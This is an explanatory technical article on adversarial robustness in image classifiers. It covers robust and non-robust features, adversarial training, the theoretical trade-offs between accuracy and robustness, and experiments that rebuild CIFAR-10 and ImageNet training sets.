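# Robust and non-robust features in image datasets and the invariances of classifiers

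## Features, perturbations and invariance

Photographs contain many patterns that help distinguish one kind of object from another. Some, such as the outline of a cat's ear, survive small changes to the pixels. Others are faint, and someone with the right software can reverse them by changing the pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) named the first kind robust features and the second kind non-robust features in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Image classifiers learn from both kinds, and the mixture they learn helps determine which changes to a picture alter their answer.

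### What a classifier is and what training minimises

An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. The image goes in as numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), and a neural network turns them into a probability for every label. The label with the highest probability is the prediction.

Most of the research uses two collections of labelled pictures, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, including cats, dogs, airplanes and trucks. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. ImageNet, in the version most researchers use, has 1,000 classes, many of them narrow, such as golden retriever, garbage truck and container ship. Networks usually take in its photographs at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers.

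A network has adjustable numbers of its own, called weights, often tens of millions of them. Training sets the weights by means of a loss, a number that grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct label. Standard training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{L}_\theta(x,y)\big]$$

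Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and 𝒟 is the distribution that both come from. The whole distribution is unavailable, so in practice the average is over the training images. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered, held-out test images that the trained network classifies correctly.

Any pattern that predicts the label scores well under the formula, which has no term for whether a person could see the pattern or how easily it could disappear.

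### Small changes with large effects

A perturbation counts as small if its size stays within a limit called the perturbation budget, written ε. The most common measure of size is the maximum norm (ℓ∞), which is the largest change to any single value in the image. The usual budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value rise or fall by at most 8. A red value of 120, for example, can end anywhere from 112 to 128. All 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can change at once.

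The Euclidean norm (ℓ2) instead limits the overall length of the perturbation, and researchers often set this limit to 0.5 on CIFAR-10. A perturbation of that length changes each value by a little more than two steps if it is spread evenly over the image. An attacker could also concentrate the perturbation in one value and change it by 127 steps, which would exceed the maximum-norm limit.

An adversarial example is an image changed within the budget so that the classifier's prediction changes but people still see the same object. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave an early explanation of why such small changes work in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose a classifier computes a score by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding the results. A perturbation η then adds w·η to the score. The attacker raises each value by ε where its weight is positive and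 lowers it by ε where the weight is negative, so that every contribution has the same sign. With n values and weights of average magnitude m, the score moves by εmn. For an ImageNet picture, changing each value by only 4/255 moves the score by about 2,360 times the average magnitude of a weight. Random noise of the same size moves the score far less because its contributions mostly cancel.

Goodfellow and colleagues treated nonlinear deep networks as roughly linear close to a given image. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, then changes each value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. With ε = 0.25, this made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered test images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. That ε is far larger than 8/255, but people can still read the altered digits.

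### Training against the worst case

If ordinary training leaves a network open to such changes, an obvious remedy is to train on them. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on original and on altered digits, and the error on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adversarial training in its later form drops the mixture and minimises the loss on the worst perturbation of each image:

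$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} \mathcal{L}_\theta(x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Δ(x) is the set of allowed perturbations of x, for instance all those of size at most 8/255. The maximization is nested inside the minimization, so for the current weights, the program first searches for the perturbation δ that increases the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image.

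The inner search cannot be exact, because the allowed set is far too large to search exhaustively. The usual substitute is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss and then moves any value that has left the budget back within it. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) examined four ImageNet networks, all trained with three such steps per image and a budget of 4/255.

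Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. Every measured figure is an upper bound, because a better attack may succeed where earlier ones failed. One of those four networks, a ResNet-101, had a standard accuracy of 71.0%, which fell to 46.5% under a hundred steps of projected gradient descent and to 42.2% under AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks. AutoAttack can also overestimate robust accuracy. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, lists a 2021 entry that scored 71.28% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and dropped to 64.20% once evaluators added perturbations computed on a different network.

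On the same leaderboard, a network with standard training correctly classifies 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, but 0% under adversarial perturbations of up to 8/255. An adversarially trained network that Madry and colleagues published in 2018 correctly classifies 87.14% of the unaltered images and 44.04% under the same perturbation limit.

That lower figure on unaltered images is typical. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. The 30 robust ImageNet networks averaged 8.5 percentage points less standard accuracy than ordinary networks of the same architecture, and 17.9 points less than the best ordinary network of any architecture. The same-architecture comparison is the fairer estimate of how much adversarial training itself reduces accuracy, but it may understate the gap because its ordinary networks were trained with older recipes.

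### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Adversarial training makes classifiers more resistant to attack but less accurate, possibly because some of what it removes helped them classify images. To state this precisely, Ilyas and colleagues begin with two classes, such as cat and dog, labelled +1 and −1.

A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number. It could measure how furry the image looks, or it could be a sum over pixels that means nothing to anyone. For convenience they rescale every feature so that its average over the data is zero and its variance is one. A classifier then adds up its features with weights and takes the sign:

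$$C(x)=\mathrm{sgn}\Big(b+\sum_{f\in F} w_f\, f(x)\Big)$$

In a deep network the features in this sum are the outputs of the last layer but one.

A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ greater than zero, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\;\ge\;\rho$$

This means that f tends to be positive on cats and negative on dogs. A feature with the opposite tendency also counts, because −f is then useful. A value of 1 would mean that f matches the label exactly.

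A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ greater than zero, if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\;\ge\;\gamma$$

For each image, the attacker picks the perturbation that pushes f furthest towards the wrong label, and the average result must still be at least γ. A useful, non-robust feature meets the earlier condition for some ρ clearly above zero but fails this one for every γ ≥ 0. It helps the classifier on unaltered images, but an attacker can perturb images so that it favours the wrong label.

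An example with invented numbers shows how two equally useful features can differ in robustness. Suppose one feature is the overall brightness of the picture and the other is a fine checkerboard pattern, computed by averaging pixel values with alternating signs. Both have a correlation of 0.4 with the label. Brightness varies a lot between photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the checkerboard average has a standard deviation of only 0.005. A perturbation of 8/255 per pixel can shift either average by about 0.031. After rescaling to unit variance, that shift is 0.26 for brightness and 6.3 for the checkerboard. Subtracting it from the correlation gives worst-case values of 0.4 − 0.26 = 0.14 for brightness and 0.4 − 6.3 = −5.9 for the checkerboard. Brightness is therefore a robust feature here, and the checkerboard is a non-robust one. Standard training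 doesn't favor either, because both are equally correlated with the label.

Whether a feature is robust depends on the chosen set of perturbations, so "robust" is an incomplete description unless that set is named. Doubling the budget to 16/255 lowers the worst-case correlation of brightness to about −0.12, which makes it non-robust as well. Changing the type of perturbation can also change which classifiers are more robust. Ecosyste.ms' *RobustBench*, a mirror of the leaderboard's documentation, includes a small test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three networks trained to resist maximum-norm perturbations classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training does help, however, when results are averaged over many types of corruption.

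These formulas depend on human perception only through the choice of Δ, which researchers keep small enough that people would not change their answer. Both conditions are averages over the data, so a robust feature may still indicate the wrong label for a particular image.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of a useful non-robust feature also covers some features whose usefulness comes entirely from a robust part. For example, the sum of a measure of furriness and a fragile pattern unrelated to the label is still correlated with "cat", but an attacker can reverse that correlation by changing the fragile pattern. They argue that such features cannot account for their experimental results, in which networks trained on non-robust features alone classified ordinary test images well.

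### Two ways to disagree with people

A classifier is invariant to a change in its input if its output stays the same when the change is made. Many invariances are useful. For example, a classifier should recognize a cat on the left or right of the picture, in morning light or under a lamp. Problems arise when a classifier's invariances differ from people's. Its output can change when people see no relevant difference, or stay the same when they do.

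A classifier correctly labels a photograph of a cat as "cat". Someone with access to the network then changes each colour value by at most eight steps, and the label becomes "dog". Anyone who looks at the picture still sees a cat, so the classifier has reacted to a change that people ignore. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example.

Another edit to the original photograph covers the cat with a small grey dog curled up in the same place. People immediately see a dog, but the classifier still outputs "cat", perhaps because the sofa and the patch of grey fur are enough to produce that label. Ignoring a change that people react to is excessive invariance. Researchers have deliberately built images with this effect, which they call invariance-based adversarial examples.

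The same network can be too sensitive to some changes and too invariant to others because of the features it uses. Its output depends on the image only through the weighted sum of features given above, so any change that leaves all those features the same also leaves the prediction the same, however striking the change is to a person. For example, if a network gives great weight to a faint texture in the fur and none to the shape of the head, an attacker can flip the label by reversing the texture, but replacing the head has no effect on the prediction.

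Robust accuracy measures oversensitivity to perturbations, not excessive invariance. A classifier that outputs "cat" for every picture is perfectly invariant, so its accuracy on the ten equal classes of CIFAR-10 is 10% with or without an attack. Its low standard accuracy reveals the problem, but subtler cases need not show up in either number. Adversarial training can itself cause excessive invariance. Goodfellow and colleagues compared it to asking for labels on new images and receiving copies of the labels of nearby ones. The copies are correct only if people would give the altered image the same label. That is usually a safe assumption at a perturbation budget of 8/255, but with a budget large enough to change the object itself, the training would teach the network to ignore the features people use to recognize it.

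### Present levels of robust accuracy

Image classifiers remain vulnerable, even when trained to resist attack. In April 2026 the best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench had a standard accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255. For ImageNet at 4/255, the table that Ecosyste.ms mirrors, from about March 2025, lists a top robust accuracy of 59.68%, and 0% for an ordinary network. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reported 71.0% on ImageNet under AutoAttack, using a billion-parameter network trained on a billion images. Multimodal models, which handle text as well as images, have a related weakness. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, adjusted random noise until CLIP, a 2021 model that scores how well a caption fits a picture, rated the fit at 0.6 or higher, compared with about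 0.3 for real photographs with simple captions. The method worked even when the caption was random letters. It sets no perturbation budget, so it doesn't measure CLIP's robust accuracy, but it shows that there are a vast number of images that CLIP matches to a caption and people would not.

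## What mathematical models of the data predict

The definitions of robust and non-robust features do not establish whether any dataset contains useful non-robust features, or whether training would make a classifier rely on them. Researchers can study these questions by inventing a distribution simple enough to analyse exactly. They know every feature in it and can calculate a classifier's accuracy with and without an attack.

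### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, used a distribution with two equally likely labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input is a list of d + 1 numbers:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

The number x₁ equals the label with probability p, say 0.95. Each of the other numbers is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η for one label and −η for the other, where η is small.

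With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 leaves the mean at 0.03 but shrinks the standard deviation to 1/√d = 0.01, because the independent errors mostly cancel. The mean is then three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the sign of the average is right 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for x₁. In general, the accuracy of the average is Φ(η√d), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

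An attacker with a maximum-norm budget of ε = 2η, which is 0.06 here, can move every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label. Their average ends up three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and its accuracy falls to 0.13%. The small shifts add up, as they do in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier. The same budget can only move x₁ from 1 to 0.94, so its sign stays the same. Under the earlier definitions, the average has a correlation of 0.95 with the label and a worst-case correlation of −0.95, compared with 0.90 and 0.84 for x₁.

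No cleverer combination of the features escapes this attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

when ε is 2η or more. The proof rests on the fact that, after the attack, the weak features have exactly the distribution that belongs to the opposite label. An attacked input therefore looks just like an unaltered input on which x₁ happens to be wrong. In both cases x₁ indicates one label and the weak features indicate the other. Let s be the share of these conflicts in which the classifier outputs the label that x₁ indicates. On unaltered data x₁ is wrong with probability 1 − p, so this costs (1 − p)s in standard accuracy. Under attack x₁ is right with probability p, so it earns ps in robust accuracy. The ratio of the two is p/(1 − p). (A classifier could also contradict x₁ and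 the weak features when they agree, but that never raises the bound.)

With p = 0.95, the ratio p/(1 − p) is 19. A standard accuracy of 99% then limits robust accuracy to 19%, and 96% limits it to 76%. A classifier that uses only x₁ has standard and robust accuracies of 95%, which is exactly the limit.

Tsipras and colleagues also derived the results of training linear classifiers on such data with a common loss. If η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975, standard training produces over 99% standard accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives the weak features no weight, because the attacker subtracts at least twice each one's average contribution. The resulting classifier has an accuracy of p with or without an attack.

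A similar pattern appears in real images when a linear classifier is trained to separate handwritten fives from sevens. Standard training gave weight even to pixels with very little correlation with the label, whereas adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Standard training on only the few most strongly correlated pixels produced a more robust classifier than adversarial training did. Digits suit this test unusually well because a linear classifier can use individual pixels to tell them apart.

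### Two Gaussian clouds

The weak features above are interchangeable. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a model in which features can differ in scale. Each class is a cloud of points with a normal (Gaussian) distribution. The clouds have their centres at μ and −μ and share a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the points vary in each direction:

$$y\in\{-1,+1\}\ \text{equally likely},\qquad x\sim\mathcal{N}(y\mu,\Sigma)$$

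Standard training here means finding the μ and Σ that make the data most probable, then classifying by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. If the coordinates vary independently, the weight of each coordinate is its mean divided by its variance. A coordinate with a small mean can have a very large weight if it varies little within a class.

Suppose the centres are at plus and minus (2, 0.2) and the standard deviations are 1 and 0.05. The weights are 2/1² = 2 and 0.2/0.05² = 80, so the second coordinate has 40 times the weight of the first. For an input labelled +1, the score averages 2 × 2 + 80 × 0.2 = 20, with a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5, so accuracy is nearly 100%. A perturbation of Euclidean length 0.4, almost entirely in the second coordinate, lowers the score by 0.4 × √(2² + 80²), or about 32. The average score becomes −12 and accuracy drops to about 0.4%.

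A classifier that uses only the first coordinate has an accuracy of about 97.7%, which the same perturbation budget reduces to 94.5%. It is also invariant to the second coordinate, so its output would stay the same if a point's second coordinate moved from 0.2 to −0.2, a typical value for the other class. If people named the object by that coordinate, this would be excessive invariance.

Ilyas and colleagues trace the weakness to a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. The attacker's budget limits ordinary Euclidean length. The classifier's output depends on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a displacement in standard deviations of the data. A shift of 0.4 amounts to 0.4 standard deviations along the first coordinate and 8 along the second. Their theorem on vulnerability replaces the fixed budget with a price C that the attacker pays for larger perturbations. Under such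 an attack, the loss of the standard solution rises by

$$\mathrm{tr}\Big[\big(I+(C\,\Sigma-I)^{-1}\big)^2\Big]-d$$

where d is the number of coordinates, I is the identity matrix and tr adds up the diagonal entries. A direction with variance σ² contributes (Cσ²/(Cσ² − 1))² − 1, which grows without limit as σ² falls towards 1/C. For a fixed total variance, the sum is smallest when every direction has the same variance, so that the two kinds of distance agree up to scale. With C = 500, the first coordinate of the example contributes 0.004 and the second contributes 24. If the two shared the same total variance equally, they would contribute 0.016 together. The loss in this theorem measures how well the fitted clouds describe the data, so it doesn't translate directly into a share of misclassified inputs.

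Their theorem on robust training states that the learner still finds the true μ but replaces Σ with

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\,\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda\, I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\,\Sigma+\tfrac14\,\Sigma^2}$$

where 1/λ is zero without an attacker and grows with the budget. The formula blends the data's own geometry with the attacker's. It adds some variance in every direction, which matters little where the variance was 1 and a great deal where it was 0.0025. The proof covers budgets up to some limit and a slightly relaxed attack that approaches the exact one as the number of dimensions grows.

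The theorem gives only the order of magnitude of λ for a given budget, so the choice of 1/λ = 0.1 in this table is arbitrary:

| Classifier | Weights on the two coordinates | Accuracy on unaltered data | Accuracy after a perturbation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard solution | 2 and 80 | over 99.99% | 0.4% |
| Blend with 1/λ = 0.1 | 1.68 and 1.71 | 98.6% | 94.9% |
| First coordinate only | 1 and 0 | 97.7% | 94.5% |

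The blend beats the classifier that ignores the brittle coordinate, both with and without the attack. Adversarial training removed the weak features completely in the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, and in a toy model in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) it dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. The Gaussian case differs from that of Tsipras and colleagues because the attacks are limited by different norms. A Euclidean budget forces the attacker to divide the perturbation among the coordinates, so a small weight on a brittle coordinate makes the classifier almost no more vulnerable. A maximum-norm budget lets the attacker change every coordinate by the full amount, so even a small weight makes the classifier more vulnerable.

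The remaining theorem concerns the gradient of the classifier's score, which is the direction in which a small change to the input has the most effect. In pictures of these gradients, Tsipras and colleagues had seen edges and other recognisable parts of the object for adversarially trained networks, and apparent noise for ordinary ones. The Gaussian model reproduces something similar. For the least favourable choice of μ, the robust classifier's gradient aligns better with the line between the class centres:

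$$\min_\mu\frac{\langle\mu,\nabla f_r(x)\rangle}{\|\mu\|\,\|\nabla f_r(x)\|}\;>\;\min_\mu\frac{\langle\mu,\nabla f(x)\rangle}{\|\mu\|\,\|\nabla f(x)\|}$$

Here f is the standard classifier and f_r is the robust one. In the example, the angle between the gradient and that line is 83 degrees for the standard solution and 40 degrees for the blend.

### Which features a network learns first

In both models, the most accurate classifier is fragile. Li and Li (2025), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, instead studied data that a network can classify almost perfectly with either robust or non-robust features, and worked out which kind training favours.

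Each image in Li and Li's model is a list of patches. Every class has a robust feature u and a non-robust feature v, and each patch contains one or the other plus random noise. The robust feature is much stronger but occurs in few patches. The attacker's budget is about equal to the strength of v, which is enough to replace v in a patch with another class's v but far too small to erase u. Li and Li compare the robust patches to a cat's ears or an elephant's nose, which occupy a small part of a photograph, while most other patches look like noise to people.

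A network that relies only on u and a network that relies only on v both reach a loss close to zero on unaltered images. Li and Li proved that standard training of a two-layer convolutional network, starting from small random weights, produces a network that relies on the non-robust features. The trained network classifies all the training images and nearly all new images correctly, but fails on nearly all of them once an attacker swaps the non-robust features. The attacker doesn't need to see the network, because the perturbation depends only on the data. This may help explain why adversarial examples made for one network often work on another.

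The outcome depends on which weights grow faster early in training. While the weights are small, the weight on a feature grows in proportion to the cube of the feature's strength, summed over the patches that contain it. In Li and Li's simulation, each image had one robust patch of strength 2 and fifteen non-robust patches of strength 1. The total is 8 for the robust feature u and 15 for the non-robust feature v, so the weight on v grows faster. Once v is enough to classify the training images, the loss is nearly zero, and further training does little to increase the weight on u. The argument therefore depends heavily on the assumption that there are enough non-robust patches. If the robust patch had strength 3, the total for u would be 27, and its weight would grow faster.

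Li and Li also proved that adversarial training reaches the robust solution in two phases. At first the weights are so small that the attack has little effect, and the network learns v much as before. Once the weight on v is large enough, the attack cancels v and that weight stops growing. The attack cannot cancel u, so the weight on u keeps rising and overtakes the weight on v. In the simulation, the change came at about epoch 150 of 1,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Until then, standard accuracy was perfect and robust accuracy was zero.

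The proofs cover two-layer networks and attacks that take a single gradient step. Li and Li also tested deeper networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, using images rebuilt by the method of Ilyas and colleagues. With standard training, the networks mainly learned non-robust features, while adversarial training suppressed those features and strengthened the robust ones.

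### Two ways to build a useful non-robust feature

All of these models specify in advance which features are useful and which are fragile. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for features with both properties in the truck and frog pictures of CIFAR-10. He considered linear features, which multiply the pixel values by a list of weights a and add up the results. For these the worst-case correlation splits neatly into two terms:

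$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]=\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]-\varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

The first term is the feature's usefulness, and the fraction is its non-robustness. Its numerator is the furthest a perturbation of size one can move the weighted sum, and its denominator is how much the sum varies from image to image.

Goh computed the usefulness and robustness of the main patterns of variation in the pictures. Patterns of fine detail were less useful and less robust than coarse ones, and no single pattern was clearly both useful and fragile. He then combined patterns in two ways to build features that were both.

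One construction multiplies each pattern below some level of robustness by the sign of its correlation with the label, then adds up the results. Each pattern is nearly useless alone, but together they predict the label, as do the weak features described by Tsipras and colleagues.

The other construction mixes a robust pattern, such as furriness, with an unrelated fragile one. Suppose the robust pattern has a correlation of 0.4 and an attacker can shift it by 0.1, while the fragile one has a correlation of zero and an attacker can shift it by 6. If they vary independently, their sum, rescaled to unit variance, has a correlation of 0.28, which an attacker can push to about −3.9 or lower.

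The definition thus covers two different situations. A classifier that stops using the fragile patterns loses accuracy in the first construction, where they carried information, but not in the second, where it would do better without them. Goh noted that the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues distinguish the two cases, and described finding a definition that does so as an open problem.

### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

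Tsipras and colleagues showed that a conflict between robustness and accuracy can be inherent in the data. Even with complete knowledge of the probabilities in their distribution, the most accurate classifier possible is fragile, so neither more data nor a better network would remove the conflict. One objection is that people seem to be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues replied that networks outscore people on some benchmarks, possibly by using brittle features that people ignore.

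In other models, accuracy and robustness do not conflict. In Li and Li's patch data, a network can be almost perfectly accurate and robust. Ilyas and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which many boundaries separate the classes perfectly. Standard training selects a fragile one, while adversarial training finds a boundary that is both accurate and robust. In cases like these, the fragility comes from which classifier standard training selects.

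Li and Li cite a finding by Yang and colleagues (2020) that images of different classes usually lie much further apart than the perturbation budget. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that accuracy and robustness are compatible for photographs. In the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, with 10,000 weak features, two inputs from opposite classes almost always differ by more than 4 in some coordinate. The trade-off still holds there, even though the attack changes each coordinate by only 0.06.

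Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, proved a more favourable result for two-class problems with a rich enough family of classifiers. They measured accuracy geometrically, by how far a robust classifier lies from the most accurate possible one. This distance is at most of order √ε or ε, depending on how regular the most accurate classifier is, so it vanishes as the budget ε shrinks. But a classifier only a short distance away can still make many errors. In the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, a shift of 0.06 per coordinate is enough to reverse almost every answer.

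A shortage of data may partly explain why robust classifiers are less accurate. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two Gaussian clouds that a classifier can separate with 99% accuracy after seeing a single example. To be equally accurate under a maximum-norm attack, it needs a number of examples that grows roughly as ε²√d, where ε is the largest change allowed to each value and d is the number of values, whatever the learning method. In a variant where every value is −1 or +1, linear classifiers again need many more examples, but a classifier that first rounds each value to −1 or +1 removes the perturbation and needs no extra examples. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this is why robustness is easier to achieve on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network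 fitted the training images even under attack, but reached only 47% robust accuracy on test images.

Tsipras and colleagues, also in 2018, found that adversarial training can either raise or lower standard accuracy. On MNIST, adversarial training with a budget of 0.1 gave 99.36% standard accuracy, compared with 99.31% for standard training. On CIFAR-10, standard training gave 92.20%, and adversarial training lowered this to 89.64% at a budget of 2/255 and 79.57% at 8/255. Adversarial training improved standard accuracy on small training sets, especially on MNIST, but reduced it on large ones, so a shortage of data cannot fully explain the reduction.

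But much of that loss on CIFAR-10 was avoidable. At the same budget of 8/255, the best robust network on RobustBench in April 2026 had a higher standard accuracy than the ordinary network of 2018. Robust networks still lose some standard accuracy in practice, as Bunzel's comparison of ImageNet networks showed, and *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) describes the trade-off as hard to handle, though extra unlabelled data reduces it. No one has shown how much of the remaining gap is unavoidable for photographs, whose true distribution nobody can write down.

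### Results that do not carry over to photographs

A proof about an invented distribution shows that something can happen and why. It applies to photographs only if they resemble the distribution in the relevant respects, and for some results they clearly don't. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (Hayes, 2020) describes a linear classifier trained on one-dimensional data with class means of +1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1. Adversarial training allowed perturbations of up to 20, enough to move almost every training point far onto the other class's side. The classifier still reached a standard accuracy of 84.06%, compared with a best possible accuracy of 84.13%.

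This works because the classifier has a single weight, and any positive value gives the best possible accuracy. The data and the attack both push a negative weight up, so it returns above zero in one step. The attack pushes a positive weight down, but the data partly offset this, so it falls more slowly. The weight therefore oscillates around zero and spends more steps above it than below. This advantage shrinks as the attack's budget grows.

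Hayes then trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 127/255 and 255/255. Its accuracy never rose above 10%, the level of random guessing. The experiment shows that a property proved for Gaussian data and linear classifiers can be absent from deep networks trained on photographs. Hayes's result doesn't contradict the theorems on the trade-off, because these budgets are many times larger than the usual 8/255 and he made no claim about the robustness of his linear classifier.

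Li and Li raise a related objection to earlier linear models. In some of these models, with Gaussian classes and Euclidean perturbations, standard and adversarial training converge to the same maximum-margin boundary. Standard training would then be enough for robustness, but it isn't enough for real networks.

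## Experiments that rebuild the training set

Researchers can't specify the features of photographs in advance, as they can in mathematical models. Ilyas and colleagues instead altered the images or labels of existing datasets so that mainly one kind of feature still predicted the label. They then trained new networks on the altered data with standard training and tested them on ordinary photographs. A network can do well on that test only if what it learned from the altered data also predicts the labels of real images.

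### Filtering images through a robust network

To build a "robustified" version of CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network C as a filter. Ideally, every feature that C uses would stay as useful as before, and every other feature would become useless:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_R}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]=\begin{cases}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] & \text{if } f\in F_C\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

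Here F_C is the set of features that C uses, 𝒟 is the original distribution and 𝒟̂_R is the new one. Let g(x) be the activations of C's penultimate layer for an image x, which are the values of the features in F_C.

Suppose x is a training picture of a dog. A program picks another training picture at random, say a truck, and changes its pixels to bring its activations as close as possible to the dog's:

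$$\min_{x_r}\;\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2$$

The search takes 1,000 steps of equal length. After each step, the program resets any pixel value that has left the valid range. The search has no perturbation budget, so the truck can change beyond recognition. The program saves the result with the label "dog" and repeats the process for every other training image.

The random starting picture is meant to make all other features useless for predicting the label. Any trace of the truck is unrelated to the label "dog", because the program could just as well have started from a ship or a frog. This works only if matching the activations doesn't change the features outside F_C, which Ilyas and colleagues assume because they have no access to those features.

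As a control, they repeated the procedure with a network that had received standard training. The finished pictures mostly still resemble the starting pictures, so people see a truck with the label "dog". When the robust network is the filter, the finished pictures broadly resemble the images they were made to match, and the truck turns into something like a dog.

Ilyas and colleagues then gave new networks standard training on each set and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test images, with attacks of Euclidean length 0.25 and 0.5:

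| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.25 | Robust accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard training, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard training, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the images raised robust accuracy at 0.25 from 4.49% to 48.20%, still far below the 82.48% of the network used as the filter. The control shows that rebuilding the images does not by itself produce this effect.

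The control images also produced higher standard accuracy than the robustified images, although most of them look mislabeled to people. The network had therefore learned to classify real photographs from patterns that people barely notice. When the search started from random noise instead of a photograph, the robustified images gave similar results (84.10% standard accuracy and 48.27% robust accuracy at 0.25), but the control images gave only 45.60% standard accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that the control images made from noise may differ too much from real photographs.

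To check that their attack was strong enough, Ilyas and colleagues tried up to 2,500 steps of projected gradient descent and a different attack loss. Robust accuracy at 0.25 levelled off at about 48%. They also considered whether the rebuilt images might encode the weights of the filter network. This is unlikely, because new networks with a different architecture gave the same results.

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) concluded only that no standard ingredient of training, such as the optimiser or the type of network, makes a classifier fragile on every dataset. Their evidence was that networks with all the usual ingredients became fairly robust when trained on the robustified images.

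### Relabelling a perturbed dog

The robustified images show that removing features from the data can make a network more robust. To test whether non-robust features are enough to classify photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which a small perturbation links each image to its label.

They began by giving a ResNet-50, a common image network, standard training on CIFAR-10. Take again a training picture x of a dog. A program chooses a target class t, say "frog", and searches within the budget for a version of the picture that the network classifies as a frog:

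$$x_{adv}=\underset{\|x'-x\|_2\le\varepsilon}{\arg\min}\;\mathcal{L}_C(x',t)$$

The loss ℒ_C(x′, t) is small when the trained network assigns a high probability to t. The budget ε is the usual 0.5 in Euclidean distance, and the search takes 100 steps. People still see the same dog, but the network outputs "frog", and the program saves the altered image with that label.

This dataset has two versions, which differ in how the program chooses t. In D_rand it draws t at random for each image, so one dog is labelled "frog", another "ship", and about one in ten keeps the label "dog". In D_det each label moves one place down the list of classes, so every dog is labelled "frog", and all the images labelled "dog" show deer.

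Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network from random weights on the altered images and their new labels. They tested it on unaltered photographs with their usual labels, so the correct output for a dog was "dog". They ran the same experiment on restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and insect. The budget there was 3, or about two colour steps per value if spread evenly over a 224 by 224 picture.

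| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet test images |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| D_rand | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| D_det | 43.7% | 64.4% |

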